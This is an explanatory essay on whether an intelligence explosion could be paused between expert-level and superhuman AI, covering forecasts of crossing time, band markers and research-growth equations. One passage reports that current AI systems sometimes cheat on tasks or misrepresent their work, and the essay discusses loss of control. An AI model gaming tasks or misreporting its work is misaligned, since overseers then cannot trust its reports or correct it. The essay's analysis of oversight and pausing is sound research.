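# Pausing an intelligence explosion between human-level and superhuman AI

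## What it would mean to pause an intelligence explosion partway

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. Many AI researchers think one could happen soon. Some people propose pausing when AI roughly matches the best human experts, so that society can use such systems before anyone builds something far stronger. The main objection is that once AI does the research, it might go from expert level to far beyond any human group within weeks or even days, too fast for a company or government to stop it partway.

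The band is the range of capability in dispute, from AI that can do the work of top human researchers to AI far more capable than any human group. The crossing time is the calendar time AI progress takes to get from the bottom of the band to the top.

### How AI research could speed itself up

A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers with an automatic procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well on many examples and tasks. This is called a training run, and for a leading model it can last three months or more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as "grown more than designed". He adds that the company's large training runs are experiments, and that their results sometimes surprise the people running them.

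Much of the research comes before the big training run. A researcher thinks of a new way to choose training data, for example, then codes it, tries it on a small network and compares the result with the old method. Ideas that work go on to larger trials and eventually into the next big run. All of this takes compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems and test ideas. When better methods give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute, researchers call this algorithmic progress.

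AI systems already do a good part of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI completed 1% of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The paper's 22 authors include Pachocki, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper also reports that the systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish. So AI research has not yet reached full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every research task of an AI company's staff.

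Fully automating AI research would make the research workforce much larger. Training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as running it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, so a company that has just trained an automated researcher already has the chips to run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. The copies would build a better AI system, which would make the workforce larger or more capable, and that workforce would build a better system still. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement.

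This kind of loop doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up compute, some tasks may resist automation, and training runs take time. Economists capture how much harder ideas get to find with a number called the returns to research effort (r). Once AI does all the research, and if nothing else is limiting, progress speeds up if r is above 1.

How suddenly an intelligence explosion could happen depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by their delays. Software improvements take about three months if they require training a new model, and much less if developers only adjust an existing one. Chips with better designs take many months to manufacture. Making more chips requires new factories, which take years to build. The software loop will therefore probably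 start first and run fastest. If it is strong enough by itself, it will produce a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This is the hardest kind to pause, because it could get well under way inside a company without outsiders seeing anything.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could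 design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The argument does not establish how fast an intelligence explosion would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that the speed would depend on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. When k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, was 1.0006, neutron output doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. They had that much time only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

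Yudkowsky meant the reactor as an illustration and warned against arguing from it. He noted that uranium does not try to push the control rod back out. Still, the example fits the question of a pause fairly well, because a tiny difference in a number that doesn't show on the output graph separated a reaction people could stop by hand from one they could not. Fermi had worked out the physics beforehand, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI research.

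For AI, Yudkowsky sketched three cases. In the "fizzle", returns diminish and progress stalls. In the "combustion", a view he loosely attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year, which leaves people some chance to react. In the "explosion", a single system improves itself on short timescales without waiting for new chip factories.

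Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, turned the question into one of duration in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every area. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out Bostrom's division:

| Transition from human level to superintelligence | Duration |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
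| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

Bostrom described the speed of the transition as the effort going into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He expected the effort to climb steeply after a "crossover", when the AI itself drives most of its own improvement, and concluded that a fast or moderate transition was likelier than a slow one. The guide argues that this case is weak. Bostrom had pointed to easy gains, such as a new AI reading the whole internet, but developers would probably have used those up on the way to human level. This criticism has held up, since today's models have already trained on much of the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But it doesn't apply to the crossover, and the case for a fast transition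 now rests mostly on AI doing the research.

### Pausing, pacing and banning

A pause means deliberately stopping AI capability from increasing past a chosen level while existing systems stay in use. Pausing at expert level is attractive because the systems would be extremely useful, including for working out how to make stronger ones safe. Researchers could also test real systems where they now have to guess. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have human-level AI to study, followed by quickly diminishing returns. He so favours getting there fast and then pausing for perhaps weeks to months before deployment. Others want a much longer pause, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

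Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities can rise, without stopping their growth. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider capping how much capabilities can increase within a given period, or making further development conditional on adequate safety measures. Pachocki similarly hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until developers share safety standards.

A permanent ban rules out any AI above some capability level. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023) argues against developing superhuman general-purpose AI.

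These policies can fail in different ways. A pause at expert level depends on timing, because somebody has to recognise that level as AI reaches it, and a late decision overshoots. Pacing slows progress through the band, which gives people longer to notice trouble, but regulators need frequent and trustworthy measurements to enforce a speed limit. A ban drawn well below the band avoids the timing problem but has to hold indefinitely. If several companies or countries could go ahead, all of these policies also need verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. *Stop AI now* points out that a country that pauses alone gets a few months, or with luck a few years, before its rivals catch up.

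### The argument that nobody could stop in time

The objection to a pause at expert level has four steps, and each one is open to a different test.

1. **The band is narrow when measured in research effort.** A system at the top could do vastly more than one at the bottom, yet a modest amount of further algorithmic progress might be enough to get from one to the other. To test this, one has to mark the two ends of the band and measure its width.
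2. **Progress is already fast when AI enters the band.** AI that matches top researchers will have been helping with the research for some time, and millions of copies can then join in. The evidence to look for is how much AI speeds up research now, and whether it can carry a long research project through from start to finish.
3. **Crossing time is therefore shorter than reaction time.** Reaction time runs from the first reliable warning sign to an actual halt. Testing this step means calculating the crossing time, correcting it for the limits on AI research, and comparing it with the time that a company or government needs to get from a warning to a halt.
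4. **So people must arrange the stop beforehand or place it lower.** This becomes a practical matter of choosing a stopping level and keeping the pause in force.

The first two premises must both be true. At today's pace, AI could take years to cross even a fairly narrow band, and a wide enough band would take a while to cross even at explosive speed. The third premise requires numbers, because a narrow band and fast progress do not by themselves mean that crossing the band would take less time than reacting.

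Preparation can also shorten reaction time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that events would move much faster than human institutions are designed to handle, which is a good reason to doubt that an improvised halt would work. A halt could be much quicker if its triggers were already agreed and people were already authorised to act on them. That leaves two options. Preparing the halt in advance keeps expert-level AI as the goal, while stopping at a lower level of capability gives up some of what made the proposal attractive.

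### Who expects what

Few forecasts have AI going from human-level to superhuman in days. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls that idea absurd because science and engineering projects take longer than that, though it allows that advanced AI might shorten them somewhat. Those who expect an explosion more often predict that it would take months. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the online essay series *Situational Awareness*, forecasts a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate that AI would take less than a year to go from human-level at AI research to vastly superhuman.

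Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he considers one credible enough that he supports a moratorium on superintelligence, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In Tom Reed's summary of that conversation, Irving says the companies' plans for alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they would still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

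Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training AI from human feedback (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Christiano, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, 2026). He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

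Christiano thinks full automation could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. After that, if the feedback loop is strong enough, the field could make more algorithmic progress in six months than it has since the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Gradual progress toward full automation could still lead into a very fast period, so a gradual start would not guarantee time to stop later.

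His scenario fits nine years of progress into six months, which is about 18 times the average pace since 2017. At that rate, a year's worth of progress would take just under three weeks. If the band is one such year wide, that is roughly how long there would be to pause before AI crosses it. If it is five years wide, there would be a little over three months. Progress that keeps accelerating would be slower than this average at first and faster later, so the time available also depends on where in the six months the band begins.

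The forecasts also do not all use the same start and end points. Christiano counts from full automation. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord define the speed of takeoff as the time from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or to a world in which AI does almost all the productive work. Two people could therefore agree about every event along the way and still give very different crossing times.

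## Marking the ends of the band and measuring its width

Estimating a crossing time requires first deciding where the band starts and ends. For a pause, the most useful bottom is the point at which AI can take over AI research, because progress could then start to accelerate out of control. The top is harder to place. One way to measure the distance between them is to look at how long AI took to pass through the human range at other tasks. The other is to estimate how many years human researchers would need to make the same progress.

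### Why "human-level" is a poor marker

AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than the term "human-level AI" suggests. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), AI has recently proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force. It has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Yet GPT-6 still can't do some debugging that people can. There is no good answer to whether such a system is human-level. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first AI to match the median person at most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

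*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that intelligence is not a single linear quantity. If that is right, even a system with outstanding general intelligence will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, so a silly mistake is weak evidence that AI is still safely below the band. A brilliant proof is likewise weak evidence that AI can run a research programme, because excellent performance on one kind of task does not show broad ability.

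The human side of the comparison is also hard to define. It could mean the median person, a skilled professional or the best person alive, and people get more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are truly general, and considers "AI that can do everything a human can do" a flawed way to describe where AI is going. A specialised AI could also enter the band just by being good at AI research, however badly it did at other things.

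### Where to put the two ends

One way to mark the bottom of the band is by the share of jobs AI can do, weighted by economic value, as Tom Davidson did in his 2023 forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a more demanding threshold, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI meets this threshold if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

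A marker based on all jobs could come too late, because companies may automate AI research before the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expect companies to automate it early because they have strong incentives to do so, the data is easy for them to get, and the work is mostly cognitive.

The second option is to mark the bottom of the band by AI's ability to do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that could handle the entire development cycle on its own, which some analysts regard as the critical threshold. The AI Futures Project splits this threshold into two milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing good experiments and learning the right things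 from them, a skill called research taste. The second milestone makes the best bottom for the band because it is close to full automation of AI research, the cause of the danger, although outsiders may not notice when it is reached.

For the top of the band, Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only 2010 technology, so they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem. The AI Futures Project instead compares AI with individuals, and defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

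AI could reach these two tops at different times. Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies working together as one system, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run that many. If the human group has 30,000 experts, they do 300,000 person-years of work in ten years. A million equally good AI researchers could do the same work in under four months. On a problem that divides neatly into parts, AI could therefore beat the group through numbers alone, before any copy was better than the best human. Most hard problems do not divide so neatly, but the top of the band may still be closer than it seems when comparing individuals.

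### How long AI took to pass through the human range

The research group AI Impacts has timed this for several tasks:

| Task | Time to cross the human range | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years, beginner to superhuman | 14 years |
| Go | Over 30 years, beginner to superhuman | 3 years |
| English draughts | Over 30 years, beginner to superhuman | |
| StarCraft | About 20 years, beginner to high professional | |
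| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 3 years, untrained to trained human | 5 years |

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957, with a program rated around 800 on the Elo scale, about the level of a human beginner. The early ratings come from poorly sourced charts. It ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall. Even in a game with a single agreed score, the date when AI became superhuman differs by nine years depending on whether the marker is beating the world champion in a match or passing the highest human rating.

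The pace varies widely from task to task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go programs reached beginner level before 1987 and superhuman level in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, computers took over 14 years to match an untrained human and only three more to match a trained one. The figures for draughts and StarCraft come from AI Impacts' summaries.

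Most of these years cover the range below the band, from weak humans to the best. The period after AI matched the best humans is more relevant to a pause. AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, says that AI took only years to go from matching the best chess and Go players to far surpassing them. It suggests that human intelligence may occupy a small part of a much larger range, and that AI would quickly move past the human part.

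The chess ratings give this idea some support, but they show no sudden burst of progress. Programs gained about 43 points a year while passing through the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after it. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which is 676 points above the highest human rating ever. If the machine and human scales are comparable, the best human could expect to score about 2% of the available points in a match against that program.

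That program would still not count as superintelligent at chess by a test like the AI Futures Project's. Professional level is around 2200 and the best human rating is 2882. Adding twice that gap to the best human rating gives 4246, and the program had come only halfway from 2882 to that mark. An AI could therefore beat people at everything that matters long before it reached the top of the band, which is a good reason not to treat the whole band as time to spare.

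These cases may be a poor guide to AI research because people drove the progress. Programmers designed better chess programs and engineers built faster chips without help from the programs, whereas an AI that was better at AI research would help build its successor. The historical times could therefore be far too long. They could also be too short, because a chess game can be played quickly and has a clear result, while a research idea may need an expensive experiment whose result is hard to interpret.

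The sample is also small. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, set out to time more tasks but changed direction, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Without scores for ordinary people, nobody can say when those programs entered the human range.

### Measuring the band in years of human research

The second method explicitly accounts for AI's help. Its best-known use is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the reasoning behind that timeline in their forecast.

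Lifland described the method on the podcast AXRP, in *50* (2026). He and Kokotajlo consider a company that has just built an AI that codes better than any human. They first estimate the "human-only" time, which is how long the company's staff would need to reach the next milestone if they couldn't use that AI for research. They then divide this time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the work goes with the AI's help. They hold the company's computing power fixed, so that all the progress comes from better software.

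| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only years to next | Speed-up multiplier | Calendar years to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best coder, but 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | 4 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all of AI research | 19 | 25 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median | 95 | 250 | 0.16 |
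| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best professional by twice the gap between best and median, at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 | – |

The times in the table are medians, except that the first human-only figure leaves out a 15% chance that the gap is zero.

The 19 years in the second row come from a short chain of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field will have done about 10 years of research, at 2025's pace, by the time AI matches a company's median researcher. Humans alone would then take another 5 years to get AI to the level of the best researcher, which brings the total to 15 years, or 1.5 times as much. The next milestone is twice as far away, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 19. If the guess of 5 years were 10, the same steps would give 60.

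Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 in several ways. One starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work, which, judging from small informal surveys, would cut the pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then reduce the result to 26 because copies share the same blind spots. A survey of five current or former staff of AI companies gave 24 after adjustments. A third approach, which multiplied together the separate ways in which AI would help, gave 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland discounted this because it felt too high.

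To get the multiplier of 250, they asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best. The median answer implied that better research taste alone would make research 3.25 times faster than with median researchers. Two jumps of that size give a factor of roughly 10, and 25 × 10 is 250.

Now the division. At the starting speed-up of 25, 19 years of human research would take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. At the final speed-up of 250 it would take four weeks. The real figure lies in between, because the AI gets better along the way. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each human-only year of progress, the interval takes:

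(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

The research takes three and a half months, which matches the median of Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The first half takes about 82 days and the second half about 26.

*AI 2027* puts the two gaps between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence at a total of 114 years of human research, which doesn't fit the claim that the band is narrow in terms of research effort. AI crosses the band quickly in this forecast only because the multipliers are so high. The two median calendar times add up to five and a half months, though the forecast's median dates for the two milestones are nine months apart, because medians of lopsided distributions do not simply add. If the multipliers were ten times too high, the five and a half months would become more than four and a half years.

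Kokotajlo and Lifland gave wide 80% ranges for both estimates, from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year figure and from two weeks to 56 years for the calendar time. Three professional forecasters, who assumed that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, gave medians of 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year. They thought the gap was narrower than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but expected AI to take three times as long to cross it. Their medians imply an average speed-up of about 12, compared with about 64 in the calculation above.

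### How the forecasts have changed

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They argued this was unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is probably the human-only years, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The question assumes that a company builds a superhuman coder and leaves it switched off, which will never happen.

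The same month, the AI Futures Project released a new model that no longer uses human-only years. It simulates coding and research taste separately, allows for growing computing power, and makes each software improvement harder to find than the last. The group estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, so the historical method is now an input to the forecast. This was the main reason the new model's median crossing was slower than *AI 2027*'s, which was about a year. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a crossing at least that fast.

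After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland estimated a 30% chance that AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance that it takes under three years. In the interview, which AXRP published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. These figures start from a weaker milestone than *AI 2027* did, because an automated coder only has to replace the human coders, without also being 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous.

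The forecasts for when AI reaches that milestone have moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid 2028 and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Progress in coding had been faster than they expected. They extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons, criticised this approach in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and found that changing one setting, which controls whether the trend accelerates, could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

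The AI Futures Project has since switched to relying mainly on coding uplift, the number of times faster a company's software engineers work with AI's help (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that AI could replace all the coders when uplift reaches about 20. The part above 1 would then have grown from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift is a better measure than time horizon because a company can watch it rise toward a fairly definite value, while nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough.

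The update also counts the time it takes to train a model with each new set of methods, which earlier versions left out. This makes very fast crossings less likely. But early results from a new test of research taste led Lifland to expect that skill to improve faster, which would shorten the crossing. The forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right assumption for judging a pause, because the relevant speed is how fast AI would cross the band if nobody stopped it.

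### How a wrong marker would mislead someone trying to stop

Suppose that a company needs three months to get from a warning to a halt, and that *AI 2027*'s medians are right. If the company starts when AI can do all of its research, it has about five and a half months before superintelligence, so it can stop in time, though by then AI will be most of the way to the next milestone. If it waits until AI is clearly better than its best researchers at everything they do, AI may already have reached the superintelligent researcher milestone, leaving about two months, which is too little time to stop before superintelligence. A company that relied on a marker based on the whole economy could easily start this late, because AI might still be failing at some ordinary jobs while it transformed AI research.

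A marker can also be reached too early. Anyone who had treated a major mathematical proof as the start of the band would have called for a halt in 2026, while human researchers were still doing essential work. Pausing then would mean giving up the expert-level systems that make the pause attractive, and people might take the next warning less seriously. The new research-taste test carries a similar risk. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results that put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Much of research taste is deciding what to work on when there is no known answer to check against.

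Full automation of coding seems a sensible early warning of full automation of research, since it should come first. In *AI 2027*, it gives about four months' notice at the median. But Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder already being a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. In that case, a company that waited until it no longer needed human coders would get no warning.

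## Calculating how long the crossing would take

The timeline in *AI 2027* depends on guesses about how long people would need to build superintelligence without AI's help. Another approach starts from how fast AI software has been improving and calculates how that pace would change once AI did all the research. This needs three inputs: how fast progress is going when AI enters the band, whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later, and how many improvements lie between the bottom of the band and the top. There is some historical data on the first two, although it is poor, and the third is still a guess.

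### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues set out the standard model in the supplement to their paper. It is a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research leads to economic growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. The simplest way to measure it is by efficiency, so that A doubles when the same capability takes half as much compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising at a given moment. E is the effective amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The other two symbols are constants that researchers estimate from past progress:

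- λ (lambda) says how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they achieve less than that, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
- β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size doubles A at regular intervals. If β is 1, each doubling takes the same staff twice as long as the one before.

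When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, better software itself adds to the labour. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. If all the gains make AI cheaper to run, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many automated researchers each time A doubles. If the gains go into making each system more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

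dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the percentage by which software improves per unit of time:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time, and if λ is smaller, each takes longer than the last. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. One can also think of r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

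In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's first paper on the subject that r could well be above 1. They compared how fast AI software was improving with how fast the number of researchers was growing, and found that the software was probably improving faster. They kept the stock of chips fixed, and the equation leaves out the compute needed for experiments and the time training runs take.

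### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

For their own calculation, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. These are averages of estimates that *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward) and language models.

The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next one takes 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 76%, as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long it takes software improvements to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Successive doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and so on.

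For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the doublings:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation is cautious in one way, because it assumes that a company that had just automated all of its research would at first go no faster than it does now. The equation doesn't help find a better starting pace. Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of automated researchers comes from dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI agent uses on a research task that takes a person a working day. The result is 20 million, which they think could be ten times too high or too low. Even 2 million would be a thousand times as many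 researchers as a company with a staff of 2,000 has. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that a thousand times the labour makes progress about 16,000 times faster, so the first doubling would take about 12 minutes.

As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation puts no limit on how much research can go on in parallel, so in the equation a huge number of researchers makes huge progress at once. In reality, they would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Economists originally used the equation for growth of a few percent a year, and there is little reason to trust it when labour jumps a thousandfold. Any realistic calculation has to estimate the initial speed-up separately.

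However, the calculation is aggressive in using a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1. The value of λ matters because r determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on λ, since λ − β equals λ × (1 − 1/r). If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and progress takes about three years to become ten times faster.

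### How much is known about r

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with the field's software progress. Others have used different data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from computer vision and makes a series of adjustments. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks mainly at the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. It also lists an earlier estimate from computer chess.

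| Source and field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Forethought, computer vision with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Earlier estimate, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

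Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and there are reasons to doubt that one too. Language-model researchers borrow ideas from other fields, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind their progress. The Transformer, for example, uses a technique that computer-vision researchers developed. Ho and Whitfill think that including slower-growing academic research would probably raise r. But Chan and colleagues note that all the estimates come from a period when companies were adding compute very quickly. Some apparent software progress may have depended on the extra chips, in which case r would be lower in an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

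Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's staff and spending on compute instead of papers. On a logarithmic scale, they estimate that compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while software progress was 1.1 a year. Compute makes up about two thirds of the research budget, so total inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or roughly 0.96. Their simplest correction for fixed compute divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1.

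*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a return to research of about 1, because it estimates that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year. The paper also calculates what it would take for progress to accelerate by itself before AI does all the research. This depends on how much a given gain in efficiency improves AI's capabilities, and how much those improvements raise research productivity. Using Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the paper puts the first effect at 6.5. Each additional point on the index would then have to make AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it has been rising. This suggests that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but it is little guide to what would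 happen after full automation, when AI would be doing far more of the work.

Tadepalli questions whether a single number can describe the problem. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

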